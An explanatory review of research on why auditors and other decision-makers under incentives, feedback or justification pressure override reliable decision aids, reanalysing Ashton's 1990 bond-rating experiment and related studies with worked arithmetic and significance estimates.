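# Why motivated decision-makers override reliable decision aids: evidence from accounting and auditing

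## What is a decision aid, and when does overriding one make sense?

A decision aid is a formula, checklist, statistical model or computer program that recommends an answer to a question of judgment, which the user may accept or reject. Lenders use decision aids to decide on loans, judges use them to set bail, and audit firms use them to estimate the likelihood of fraud in a client's accounts. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in accounting and psychology ran experiments on people who had a reliable aid and a strong reason to do well, such as prize money or a duty to explain their answers. These pressures tended to improve unaided judgment, but they often made people with the aid less accurate, because they departed from its recommendations more often. The study usually cited is Robert Ashton's 1990 experiment, in which auditors predicted the ratings of corporate bonds.

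### What auditors judge, and with what help

Auditors are outside accountants who examine a company's financial statements and report whether investors can rely on them. Much of the work is checking, but several steps require judgment under uncertainty. When planning an audit, the auditor assesses fraud risk, which is the chance that managers have altered records, misapplied accounting rules or left out significant information. The auditor must also decide whether the company is likely to stay in business (the "going concern" question) and how many inventory items to test before trusting the total.

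Experience does not prepare auditors well for some of these tasks. Hayes (2006), in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision to Use*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews this research, describes a 1989 survey of audit partners by Loebbecke and colleagues. The survey found that fraud was so rare that auditors had little opportunity to learn from the cases they saw. Irrelevant details can also interfere with auditors' judgment. Hayes also describes a 1992 experiment by Hackenbrack in which auditors gave less extreme assessments of fraud exposure when the file included facts with no bearing on fraud.

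The simplest aid is a checklist. A "red flag" questionnaire lists warning signs of fraud, such as heavy pressure on executives to meet budgets or a steady decline in the quality of earnings. A bare checklist leaves the auditor to decide what conclusion to draw from the answers, while an enhanced checklist adds a rule for combining them into a conclusion. A statistical model combines information using weights that its builders estimate from past cases. A logit model, one common type, uses facts about a company to calculate a probability of fraud. Expert systems are programs that ask the user a series of questions and apply rules drawn from specialists. Users can override an aid only if it produces an answer, so most of what follows does not apply to bare checklists.

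The type of aid can matter a good deal. Eining and colleagues (1997) gave auditors a fraud assessment task. According to Hayes, auditors with an expert system did best, followed by those with a logit model, and then those with a checklist or no aid.

### Why a simple formula can predict better than an expert

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies comparing formulas with experts. In almost all of them, the formula did as well as the expert or better. The main reason is that a formula weighs the same facts the same way each time. An expert who reads the same file on two days may reach different conclusions because of tiredness, a recent memorable case, or the order in which the facts came up. This variation adds error but no information. A well-built formula also weights each fact by how well it has predicted past outcomes, which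 an expert with patchy feedback has trouble working out.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments in predicting violent*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of how likely people were to offend. Total scores on risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgment did, and the advantage remained after correcting for risk of bias in the studies. These results support the general finding, but because they concern offenders rather than company accounts, they don't establish how large the advantage is in an audit.

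A formula that beats experts working alone might still do better with an expert's help, but early results were discouraging. Peterson and Pitz (1986) asked students to predict how many games a team had won from a set of statistics. According to Hayes, students who saw a model's output predicted more accurately than those who did not, but they departed from that output and were less accurate than the model.

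### Reliance and its degrees

Judgment is *aided* when the person can see the aid's recommendation and *unaided* otherwise. *Reliance* is how closely the final answer follows the recommendation, and an *override* is a final answer that differs from it.

Parkes (2013), in *Persuasive Decision Support*, calls physical use of an aid a necessary but not sufficient precursor to reliance. In a 1990 experiment, for example, Kachelmeier and Messier required auditors to apply a sampling formula. According to Hayes's summary, the auditors chose a sample size themselves and then worked backwards until the formula produced it, so they could show a completed formula without having relied on it.

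Agreement is an ambiguous sign too, since a person may reach the aid's answer independently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. Measuring this requires knowing what the person would have answered alone, so most recent experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Older accounting studies usually measured reliance by agreement with the aid, or inferred it from accuracy, which makes some of their results harder to interpret.

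Brown and Jones (1998), whose scheme Hayes sets out, distinguish four degrees of reliance:

- Complete reliance: the user simply adopts the recommendation.
- Partial reliance: the user treats the aid as a tiebreaker, or starts from its recommendation and adjusts.
- Zero reliance: the user ignores the aid.
- Negative reliance: the user tries to outsmart the aid.

A person who ignores an aid (zero reliance) is as accurate as they would be without it. Negative reliance can make them less accurate, because a good recommendation may push them away from the right answer they would otherwise have given. The same people can rely on different aids to different degrees. In Davis's 1998 going-concern task, auditors ignored a statistical model but partially relied on an enhanced checklist. Davis noted that they could easily verify the checklist's combination rule but not the model's.

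*Underreliance* means overriding the aid when following it would be more accurate, and *overreliance* means following it when one's own answer would be more accurate. Researchers disagree on how to apply these terms. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional usage, accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance, so the label depends on how each case turned out. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the terms to totals across cases, so people underrely if they follow the aid less often than it is right and overrely if they follow it more often.

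Under both usages, someone who always follows an aid that is right 70% of the time is overrelying on it. By the first usage, the person overrelies in the 30% of cases in which the aid is wrong, and by the second, the person overrelies as a general policy. Yet if the person cannot tell the aid's good recommendations from its bad ones, no other policy has a higher expected accuracy.

### The arithmetic of overriding

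Take a batch of cases and divide them into those where the user follows the aid and those where the user overrides it. In the first group the final answers are the aid's own, so accuracy there cannot differ from the aid's. Any gain or loss must come from the second group:

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (user's accuracy on those cases − aid's accuracy on those cases)

This formula depends on how the user and the aid compare on the cases the user chooses to override, not on their overall records. Overriding can therefore help an auditor whose overall record is worse than the aid's, provided the auditor picks the right cases, and it can hurt an auditor whose record is better.

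Many tasks, such as deciding whether accounts contain fraud, have only two possible answers. An override is then right exactly when the aid is wrong. If the aid is right on 70% of the overridden cases, the user is right on the other 30%. Overriding therefore improves accuracy only on cases where the aid is right less than half the time, and such cases are hard to pick out when the aid has a good record overall. As Schoeffer and colleagues put it, a person must override more wrong recommendations than right ones to beat the aid.

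Suppose an aid is right in 70 cases out of 100, and the user overrides it in 10 of the 100, chosen at random. On average, the user spoils seven correct answers and fixes three wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 66%. If the user overrides 15% at random, accuracy falls to 64%. It falls to 58% if the user can't spot the errors but overrides 30% of the answers because the aid is wrong 30% of the time.

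Something close to this happens with real users. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI's recommendations were right about 67% of the time. One group of participants overrode about 14% of the recommendations. Right recommendations accounted for 10.0 percentage points of that and wrong ones for only 4.1, so the group's decisions were right 61.5% of the time. Had they overridden the same share at random, they would have been right about 62.5% of the time.

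Luck can hide the loss when there are few cases. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an aid is right on seven of ten cases, a user who follows seven recommendations chosen at random and overrides the other three still has an 18.3% chance of beating the aid. A handful of successful overrides is therefore weak evidence that an auditor is good at spotting an aid's mistakes.

An aid's accuracy also limits how often a user can override it without doing worse than the aid alone. An aid that is right 70% of the time makes 30 errors in every 100 cases. A user who overrides more than 60 of its recommendations will do worse than the aid, even if they correct all 30 errors, because more than 30 of the overrides will replace correct recommendations. An aid that is right 90% of the time leaves only 10 errors to correct, so the limit falls to 20 overrides.

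Overriding is even harder to justify in tasks with more than two possible answers, such as rating bonds or choosing sample sizes, because a user can replace one wrong answer with another. With three possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong recommendation and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. For that user, overriding improves accuracy only where the aid is right in fewer than a third of cases.

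Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, also account for the time a user spends considering the advice. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, 60%. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but cannot tell good ones from bad. The user then solves the remaining cases without the aid, but is right on only 40% of them because considering the advice took time. Overall accuracy is 55%, lower than either the aid or the user achieves alone.

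They then suppose that the user has some discernment and accepts 70% of the good advice but only 30% of the bad. Accuracy rises to 66%. The user does better with the aid than without it, but would do better still by following it every time.

### When the user has private information

Overriding a decision aid makes sense when the user has relevant information that the aid leaves out. For example, a statistical model might use last year's accounts to estimate whether a company will survive, when the auditor has just learned that the company's largest customer has gone bankrupt. In Meehl's well-known example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg.

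Suppose the aid is again right in 70 cases out of 100, and the auditor has information of this kind in ten of the 100. If the aid is right in only three of those ten, overriding it in all ten corrects seven answers and spoils three, which raises accuracy to 74%. Overriding it in ten cases chosen at random would lower accuracy to 66% on average.

Private information can also be about one's own accuracy. Lehner and colleagues describe a user who is right 60% of the time, against the aid's 70%, but who can predict 70% of the time whether his or her own answer will be right. If the user keeps the answers he or she expects to be right and otherwise takes the aid's, accuracy rises to about 74%. In 1,000 cases with two possible answers each, the user would keep 540 answers, of which 330 would match the aid's. The other 210 would be overrides, 126 of them right and 84 wrong, for a net gain of 42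 correct answers over always following the aid.

This result assumes that the aid's chance of being right does not depend on whether the user would be right. But when an auditor and a model use the same accounts, the companies that are hard for one to judge correctly are often hard for the other. When this happens, the auditor feels confident mainly in cases that the model also gets right, so the gain is smaller.

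The sound procedure is to rely on the model for the facts it includes and adjust its recommendation only for the facts it omits. People do not readily do this. Jones and Brown, in *The division of labor between human and computer in the presence*, tested whether decision-makers divide the work this way. Those who had the knowledge this requires were no more likely to do it than those who lacked it.

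### Three pressures that ought to help

Most experiments on motivated judgment put pressure on participants through incentives, outcome feedback, a requirement to justify their judgments, or some combination of these. Each is reasonable to use when people work without a decision aid.

The two main types of incentive are piece-rate incentives, which pay a fixed amount for each correct answer, and tournament incentives, which award a prize only to the highest scorers in a group. Careful judgment takes mental effort, and people weigh that effort against its benefit, as Raees and Papangelis note in their discussion of AI advice. Money raises the benefit, so it should make people attend more closely to the evidence.

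Outcome feedback means telling people the correct answer, or their score, after they make a judgment. It lets them notice which facts misled them and change the weight they give to each. This should be especially useful in a field like fraud detection, where people have few chances to learn from the work itself.

A justification requirement obliges people to explain their judgments, usually in writing. People who expect to give reasons should look harder for good ones and apply them more uniformly across cases, which would reduce the inconsistency that makes experts less accurate than formulas.

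All three rationales are about the quality of a person's own judgment. With an aid, accuracy also depends on how often the person overrides it, so final accuracy can fall even as the person's judgment improves. Suppose an aid for bond ratings is right 70% of the time. An auditor overrides it in 10% of cases, chosen without any special insight into when the aid is wrong, and is right in half of them. Final accuracy is 68%. A bonus then leads the auditor to work harder. The auditor's own answers are now right 60% of the time, up from 50%, but the auditor also feels more capable and overrides the aid in 30% of cases. Final accuracy drops to 67%.

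## What did Ashton's 1990 experiment with auditors find?

Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, tested how three kinds of pressure affect auditors with and without a decision aid. The 182 participants predicted corporate bond ratings. Among auditors without the aid, those competing for a prize got more ratings right than those with nothing at stake, but among auditors with the aid, those competing got slightly fewer right.

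Two later reviews give the main figures. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) compares 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn, and lists the average scores of six of Ashton's groups. Hayes describes the aid and summarises how much the auditors relied on it.

### The task and the groups

Companies borrow from investors by selling bonds, and rating agencies grade those bonds by how likely the company is to repay. The auditors saw three measures of each company's financial performance and predicted which of four rating categories its bonds belonged to. Auditors don't ordinarily rate bonds, but the task resembles the going-concern judgment because both require them to infer a company's financial health from its figures. Their answers are also easier to check than fraud assessments because each bond has a known rating.

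The aid was a simple formula, on paper, that produced a rating score. As far as the two reviews describe the task, the auditors had no private information about the companies, so they lacked the best reason to override the formula. They could still have outperformed it by noticing combinations of figures that it handled badly.

Neither review reports how accurate the formula was or what Ashton told the auditors about its accuracy. What Ashton told them could have affected the result. Hayes describes a later bond-rating experiment by Kaplan and colleagues (2001), in which 91 auditors relied less on a model when the researchers disclosed its predictive ability. In the 1990 experiment, according to Hayes, auditors under no added pressure relied on the aid partially, in proportion to its face validity, or how sound it looked to them.

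Ashton applied the pressures separately. Some auditors could win money, some received feedback on their performance, some had to justify their ratings in writing, and the rest faced none of these. Within each of these four conditions, some auditors had the aid and others did not, which makes eight groups of about 23 auditors each if the split was even. The reviews do not give the actual group sizes, the number of bonds or the auditors' experience.

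The incentive was a tournament in which the top two of 51 auditors each won $120.96. Camerer and Hogarth converted all payments to 1997 dollars, so the original prize was probably $100. An auditor with an average chance of winning could expect about $4.74, which is not much for a professional, and the wish to outperform colleagues may have mattered as much as the money. The 51 competitors may have been the two incentive groups combined, with 25 or 26 auditors in each.

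### The scores

| Pressure | Correct ratings without the aid | Correct ratings with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.64 (variance 3.57) | 6.38 (variance 1.85) |
| Incentives | 5.58 (variance 1.74) | 6.04 (variance 3.35) |
| Feedback | 5.55 | Lower than 6.38; no figure given |
| Written justification | 5.31 | Lower than 6.38; no figure given |

The numbers are group averages from Camerer and Hogarth. The two entries without numbers are based on Hayes, who reports that reliance on the aid, accuracy and consistency all fell when any of the three pressures was added.

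All three pressures helped the auditors who worked without the aid. Incentives added 0.94 correct ratings, feedback 0.91 and justification 0.67. The auditors who were offered incentives got no feedback, so they can't have learned from their mistakes during the task. They probably applied what they already knew with more care.

The aid alone increased correct ratings more than any of the pressures did. It added 1.74 correct ratings when there was no prize but only 0.46 when there was one, so the prize removed about three-quarters of the aid's advantage. Most of this 1.28-rating drop came from auditors without the aid, who got 0.94 more ratings right when there was a prize, while auditors with the aid got 0.34 fewer right.

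Auditors with both the aid and the prize still averaged more correct ratings than those with the prize alone. On these averages, an audit firm would get more correct ratings by providing the aid, whether or not it offered a prize, and would get the most by providing the aid without a prize.

Camerer and Hogarth list the experiment twice in their table, once among the studies in which incentives improved average performance and once among those in which incentives hurt it. The improvement was much larger than the harm. Both can be measured against the standard deviation, which is roughly how far an auditor's score typically falls from the group's average. Averaging the variances (the squared standard deviations) of the two groups in each comparison and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 correct ratings, both with and without the aid. Incentives therefore raised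 the average score by about 0.6 standard deviations without the aid and lowered it by about 0.2 with the aid.

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen unaided auditor with a prize at stake would outscore one without a prize about 66% of the time. Among aided auditors, one without a prize would outscore one with a prize about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the prize made no difference.

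### Could chance explain the drop?

Two groups of 23 auditors will rarely have the same average, even if the researcher treats them identically. The standard error measures how much the difference between two averages tends to vary by luck. To calculate it, divide each group's variance by the number of people in the group, add the two results and take the square root. For the aided groups, assuming 23 auditors in each, this gives:

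√(1.85/23 + 3.35/23) = 0.48

The drop of 0.34 correct ratings is about 0.7 standard errors. If incentives had no effect on aided auditors, groups of this size would still differ by at least that much about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.3 correct ratings to a gain of 0.6, so the result is compatible with incentives either seriously harming aided judgment or improving it.

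The same calculation for the other comparisons gives the following results.

| Comparison | Difference in correct ratings | Difference in standard deviations | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the aid, no incentives | +1.74 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Adding the aid, with incentives | +0.46 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Adding incentives, no aid | +0.94 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Adding incentives, with the aid | −0.34 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

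Researchers conventionally treat a difference of about two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. Only the benefit of the aid without incentives is well above that threshold. The benefit of incentives without the aid is borderline. Among auditors with incentives, the average was higher with the aid, but the difference was too small to establish that the aid helped.

These results assume equal groups, but the drop among aided auditors would be less than two standard errors however the 182 auditors were divided. Even if Ashton had put all of them into the two aided groups, with 91 in each, the standard error would fall only to 0.24, and the drop would be 1.4 standard errors. A researcher would need roughly 350 auditors in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size.

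A test on individual scores that adjusted for differences in skill or experience might be somewhat more sensitive than one calculated from averages and variances, but it would have to be much more sensitive to change the conclusion.

The evidence is stronger for an interaction, meaning that incentives had a different effect with the aid than without it. The two effects differ by 1.28 correct ratings. With 23 auditors per group, the standard error of that difference is 0.68, so the difference is about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. With 25 auditors per group, that probability would be close to 5%. The interaction seems more likely than not to be real, but one experiment with this much uncertainty is not enough to establish it.

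Even a real interaction would not show that incentives harm people who have an aid. Incentives might help unaided auditors by making them more consistent, but a formula already supplies consistency, so incentives might add nothing for auditors who have one. The effect of incentives would then be +0.94 without the aid and zero with it, giving an interaction of 0.94 even though the prize made no aided auditor do worse. The paradox in the paper's subtitle requires incentives to lower aided auditors' performance, and the only evidence for that is the 0.34 drop.

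The results for feedback and justification add some support, because aided accuracy fell under these pressures too. But the three drops are weaker evidence than three independent drops would be, because each is measured against the same group of aided auditors under no pressure. If that group happened to include a few unusually good auditors, every pressure would seem harmful. Even if the pressures made no difference, that group would have the highest average of the four about one time in four.

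The unaided groups show the opposite pattern, with the group under no pressure scoring lowest. That too would happen by luck about one time in four. Both patterns would occur together by luck about one time in sixteen, or 6%. This test is cruder than the one for the interaction because it uses only the ranking of the groups, but it gives much the same result. Pressure probably helps auditors with an aid less than it helps those without one, but it is unclear whether it makes aided auditors perform worse.

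### What the spread of scores suggests

Incentives also roughly halved the variance among auditors without the aid, from 3.57 to 1.74, but nearly doubled it among auditors with the aid, from 1.85 to 3.35.

The unaided result fits a pattern that Camerer and Hogarth found in many experiments. They argue that incentives often reduce variance by cutting the number of extreme scores from people who were not thinking hard. In the 1990 experiment, the prize seems to have helped mainly the weaker unaided auditors. An auditor one standard deviation below the average got about 2.8 ratings right without a prize and 4.3 with one, while an auditor one standard deviation above it went from about 6.5 to 6.9.

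Among auditors who had the aid, the prize apparently lowered the scores of weaker performers but not stronger ones. An aided auditor one standard deviation below the average got about 5.0 ratings right without a prize and 4.2 with one. One standard deviation above the average, the score was 7.7 without a prize and 7.9 with one.

The change in spread is at least as hard to attribute to chance as the interaction in the averages. If scores are normally distributed, with 23 auditors per group, a reversal this large in the variances would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the reversal is a pattern noticed only after seeing the data.

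Variance should rise if incentives lead some auditors to depart from the aid. Auditors who all follow the same formula on the same bonds get the same score, so the variance is zero. As they override the formula more often, and on different bonds, their scores spread out. The variance of 1.85 without incentives shows that the auditors were already overriding the aid in some cases, which agrees with the partial reliance Hayes reports.

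Camerer and Hogarth go further and interpret the aided result as people abandoning the formula. The simplest version of this idea does not fit the numbers well. Suppose that some auditors in the incentive group ignored the aid and scored like the unaided auditors who had a prize at stake, averaging 5.58, while the others scored as if there were no prize, averaging 6.38. About 43% of the group would have had to ignore the aid to bring the average down to 6.04. The variance of the combined group would then be only about 2.0, because the two kinds of auditor have similar averages and each kind varies little, but the actual variance was 3.35.

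Something must have spread the scores more widely than that. A few auditors may have done very badly. In a group of 23, two auditors with two or three correct ratings each would lower the average from 6.38 to 6.04 and raise the variance to about 3. If so, the other 21 auditors used the aid exactly as they would have without a prize, and the drop came from two people who tried to outsmart the formula or misunderstood the task.

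Alternatively, many auditors may have overridden the aid more often, with some gaining and slightly more losing. A prize for the top two scores could encourage such gambles. An audit firm could deal with two poor performers individually, but it would need a general policy if most of its staff were gambling. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require each auditor's score and how often he or she overrode the aid, not just averages and variances.

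### How good was the aid?

The two reviews also leave out the number of ratings an auditor would have got right by following the formula every time. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the auditors' overrides helped or hurt overall.

If the formula would have got seven ratings right, auditors without incentives, who got 6.38 right, lost 0.62 by overriding it. Auditors with incentives, who got 6.04 right, lost 0.96, which is about 50% more. If the formula would have got only six right, both groups beat it. The auditors with incentives would have improved on it by slightly less, but it would be wrong to call their overrides a mistake. The first case fits better with other research. Peterson and Pitz, for example, found that students given a model's output did worse than the model.

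The number of bonds also matters because it determines how reliable the aid could have been. Random guessing among four categories is right a quarter of the time. If the unaided auditors did at least that well, their 4.64 correct ratings came from at most 18 bonds. The best group was right only 35% of the time if there were 18 bonds, but 64% of the time if there were ten. An auditor might reasonably treat a formula differently in the two cases, even if it was the best guide available in both.

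A small change in behaviour could have produced the drop, because with four categories, a user who rejects a wrong recommendation and guesses is right only a third of the time. If a formula is right half the time and an auditor overrides it blindly, each override loses half a correct rating on average and recovers a sixth, a net loss of a third. One extra override per auditor would therefore lower the average score by about 0.33 correct ratings, almost exactly the 0.34 that separated the two aided groups. If the auditors chose their replacements more skilfully than that, they could have made two or three extra overrides each with the same loss.

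### How other researchers have treated the result

The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the experiment with a six-page discussion by Heiman (1990), also titled *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*. Later researchers seem to have made little use of the discussion. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists four citations of it, compared with 46 of Ashton's paper, and Camerer and Hogarth do not cite it. Ashton does not appear to have published a reply.

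Reviewers have mostly cited the experiment for the direction of its effects. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002), in *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance*, group it with other accounting studies that together show mixed results on whether incentives work. They also cite it for the idea that arousal, or stress, can affect effort, which helps explain how incentives might reduce effort as well as increase it. Hayes treats it as evidence that outside pressures, such as having to justify one's decision, reduce reliance. Ashton's 1992 follow-up, which gave 59 auditors another bond-rating task, complicates that reading because auditors who had to justify their ratings became more accurate.

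Camerer and Hogarth are more cautious about findings that incentives harm performance, which include the aided result. They classified 74 experiments by whether average performance rose or fell, and they describe their review as an informed essay rather than a formal statistical synthesis. Most often, incentives made no difference to average performance. They expected the studies in which incentives did harm to be controversial, partly because of problems with their methods, and suggested that researchers who want to study incentives might begin by trying to replicate some of them.

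## Has the same pattern appeared in other prediction experiments?

Ashton's auditors did worse with a good formula once money was at stake. Four years earlier, *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) reported a similar result with students.

### Predicting honours from grades

Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted whether each had won honours. Some participants had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. According to Camerer and Hogarth, the researchers told them how accurate the formula was and warned them that it would be hard to beat.

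One group earned nothing for accuracy, a second earned a piece rate of 10 cents per correct prediction, and a third competed in a tournament in which the best of 16 participants won a prize, probably $5 at the time. Camerer and Hogarth give two sets of accuracy figures, which do not agree.

| Incentive | Accuracy in the review's text | Accuracy in the review's table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 70% |
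| Piece-rate | 63% | 64% |
| Tournament | Not given | 66% |

The table labels its figures "control group", so they may describe only one condition of the experiment, while those in the text average over several. Either way, participants on a piece rate did worse than those with no incentive. The gap is three percentage points in the text and six in the table, or 0.6 and 1.2 predictions out of 20 respectively. The review gives no group sizes or variances for this experiment, so it is not possible to check the gap against chance as with Ashton's averages.

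Camerer and Hogarth report that participants with incentives used the formula less, but not how much less. Their accuracy allows a rough estimate. If participants chose their overrides at random, each one would reduce the number of correct predictions by 0.4 on average. An accuracy of 66% then corresponds to two overrides in 20 cases, and 63% to three and a half. By the same calculation, the table's figures correspond to no overrides in the group without incentives, two in the tournament group and three in the piece-rate group. One and a half to three extra overrides per person would therefore be enough to produce the whole drop. The true numbers would be higher if participants had some skill at spotting the formula's errors, since each override would then reduce accuracy by less.

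The sums were tiny. A participant who followed the formula every time could expect to earn $1.40, and the average participant in the piece-rate group earned about $1.26 if the figure in the text is right. But the piece-rate result helps to interpret Ashton's. His tournament may have tempted auditors to gamble on unusual answers. A piece rate gives no reason to gamble, because an override that is more likely to be wrong than right lowers expected pay. If the drop among the students is real, gambling for a prize cannot be the whole explanation.

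The experiment also weakens the idea that people override a formula only because they don't know how accurate it is. These participants knew it was right 70% of the time. They may have seen that as a score to beat, or thought a 30% error rate left plenty of room for improvement.

Later researchers also cite the experiment as evidence that outcome feedback makes predictions less consistent and therefore less accurate. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, report the 1986 paper's explanation that people tend to switch methods after a wrong prediction. Someone who always follows a formula that is right 70% of the time will still be wrong about six times in 20. With feedback, they may abandon the formula after any of these errors, even though a single error doesn't show whether the method was bad or the case was unusual.

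### Baseball fans and the most valuable player

In their second experiment, Arkes and his co-authors compared people with different amounts of knowledge. As Sieck and Arkes describe it, participants first took a quiz on the rules of baseball. They then saw three players from each of 19 years and picked the one they thought had won that year's Most Valuable Player award. For each player, they had three batting statistics and his team's position in the standings. The researchers told them they would be right about 75% of the time if they always chose the player whose team had finished highest.

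Participants who did badly on the quiz relied on this rule more and picked significantly more winners than those who did well, but the knowledgeable participants were more confident in their performance.

Overriding reduced accuracy more here than in the honours task. A person who rejected the rule at random and guessed between the other two players would, on average, lose 0.75 of a correct answer and regain 0.125, a net loss of about 0.63 per override, compared with 0.4 for the honours formula. The knowledge that the quiz measured was unlikely to make up for this loss, because someone can know the rules of baseball thoroughly without knowing how voters weigh home runs against a team's success.

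The experiment suggests that expertise can make people rely less on a decision aid even when that expertise adds little accuracy. This matters for auditing because auditors are experts too. But the researchers did not assign participants their level of knowledge. Baseball fans may also have cared more about doing well or enjoyed working out the answers themselves, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of interest. Sieck and Arkes call the evidence indirect and correlational.

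### Feedback and the use of an aid

People often neglect good aids even without pressure from an experimenter. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1991 publication by Ashton in which only two of 91 auditors consistently used an aid in a bond-rating task. These were probably the auditors who had the aid in the 1990 experiment, since 91 is half of that experiment's 182 auditors and both tasks involved three financial measures. If so, nearly all of them overrode the aid at least occasionally, including those with no prize, feedback or duty to justify their ratings, and pressure could have changed only how often they did it.

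Sieck and Arkes ran three experiments on whether feedback could reduce this neglect. Participants used five facts about a person to judge whether he or she favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that classified 77% of people correctly, but they rarely did, and they were less accurate than the equation. Outcome feedback did not make them less overconfident. In the third experiment, participants received fuller feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, after which they relied on the equation more and their judgments improved. These experiments varied feedback, not pay, so they do not test the incentive result from 1986.

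Feedback also worked in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, an experiment in which 157 people ran a simulated production plan and could see the recommendations of a simple but powerful rule. Without intervention, they underestimated the rule and did far worse than it would have. Participants who received feedback comparing their results with what they would have achieved by following the rule used it substantially more and performed better. A written description of the rule's benefits had no significant overall effect on performance.

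From ordinary outcome feedback, people learn that they were wrong, but not whether the aid would have done better over many cases. Feedback that compares their record with the aid's shows them this directly, which may be why it increased reliance, while outcome feedback seems to have reduced it in the honours task. It is not known whether such a comparison would have kept feedback from reducing reliance among Ashton's auditors.

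In another accounting experiment, *The paradoxical effects of feedback and reward on decision performance*, Chan, Sutton and Yao (2009) studied written feedback from a computerised decision aid. The title resembles that of Ashton's paper, but they built on a 1983 motivation experiment by Ryan, Mims and Koestner. That experiment had distinguished rewards that inform people how well they are doing from rewards that people experience as an attempt to control them. Chan and colleagues combined feedback from the aid with two kinds of reward, one for taking part in the task and one for performing well. The effects differed from those of the 1983 experiment, which had measured people's interest in the task and not the quality of their decisions. Chan and colleagues concluded that explaining the difference would take more research.

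This finding is a reason not to assume that whatever makes people enjoy a task will also make them decide well with an aid. The experiment tested how types of reward and feedback combine, not whether a prize makes people override good recommendations, so it is not a replication of Ashton's result.

### Harsh penalties for error

*Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) found that incentives helped people when the scoring was lenient but not when it was harsh. None of the participants had a decision aid, but the result suggests how incentives could lead people to abandon a method that works.

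In the first of five experiments, 121 people, most of them young adults, made two rounds of 30 decisions on a computer. Each time, they saw a number called W and chose a number between 1 and 1,000. The correct answer depended almost entirely on W, but nobody told them how. After each decision they saw two other numbers, which gave limited clues to the correct answer, and a score, calculated as:

score = 500 − a × (chosen number − correct number)²

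The constant *a* set the severity of the penalty. It was 0.01 in the lenient condition, 0.05 in the intermediate one and 0.50 in the exacting one. An answer that missed by 50 scored 475 points in the lenient condition but −750 in the exacting one. Participants had to come within about 224 of the correct number to score above zero in the lenient condition, and within about 32 in the exacting one.

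Half the participants received one cent for each point of their average score, up to $5, and nothing if the average was below zero. The others knew their pay did not depend on their score. The researchers compared accuracy across the conditions using the average distance between the chosen and correct numbers.

| Scoring | Average miss without incentives | Average miss with incentives |
|---|---|---|
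| Lenient | 211 | 141 |
| Intermediate | 144 | 149 |
| Exacting | 181 | 199 |

Incentives cut the average miss by a third under lenient scoring, a statistically significant improvement in both rounds. Under exacting scoring, the average miss rose by 18 with incentives, but the increase was not significant in either round. Even in the second round, where the gap was larger, it was only about 0.8 standard errors. The interaction between incentives and scoring was significant; one this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

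As with Ashton's auditors, the evidence for an interaction is stronger than the evidence that incentives did any harm. Camerer and Hogarth nonetheless list the exacting condition among the cases where incentives hurt. (Robin Hogarth was an author of both the experiment and the review.)

Hogarth and colleagues attribute the interaction to how people respond to their scores. After a good score, people are inclined to keep their method and apply it more carefully, while after a bad one they are inclined to try something else. Incentives strengthen both responses. Under exacting scoring, nearly everyone got bad scores, and only 5% of participants averaged above zero in the second round, compared with 68% under lenient scoring. People with money at stake would therefore have kept changing their approach, even when it was roughly right.

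To check this, the researchers measured how much people's answers varied for reasons unrelated to W. In the second round, this variation was 74 with incentives and 140 without in the lenient condition, and 150 with incentives and 137 without in the exacting condition. Again, the clearest effect was that incentives made people steadier under lenient scoring. The researchers also checked whether participants under exacting scoring had given up once they saw that they could not earn anything, but found no sign of this in the time people spent or in their progress towards the end of each round.

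In a second experiment, 80 people received a target to beat instead of money. The researchers presented the target as the median score of earlier participants, but had set it either very high or very low. High targets improved performance when scoring was lenient and worsened it when scoring was exacting, but this interaction was significant only in the first round.

In a third experiment, nearly everyone earned something and people with better scores earned more, with no cut-off at zero. Incentives no longer had a significant effect on accuracy under either kind of scoring, although people with incentives spent about 29 minutes on the first round, compared with 21 for those without. The researchers concluded that incentives matter when they sharply separate success from failure. Each prediction in the honours task was either right or wrong, so its piece rate may have acted more like the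 payment in the first experiment.

In the fifth experiment, people saw both their score and the correct number after each decision. Exacting scoring then led to better accuracy than lenient scoring, and incentives made no difference. The researchers had removed 11 of the 90 participants as outliers, ten of them from the exacting conditions, and they advise caution in interpreting this result. The result still suggests that a harsh score does less damage when people can also see how to improve.

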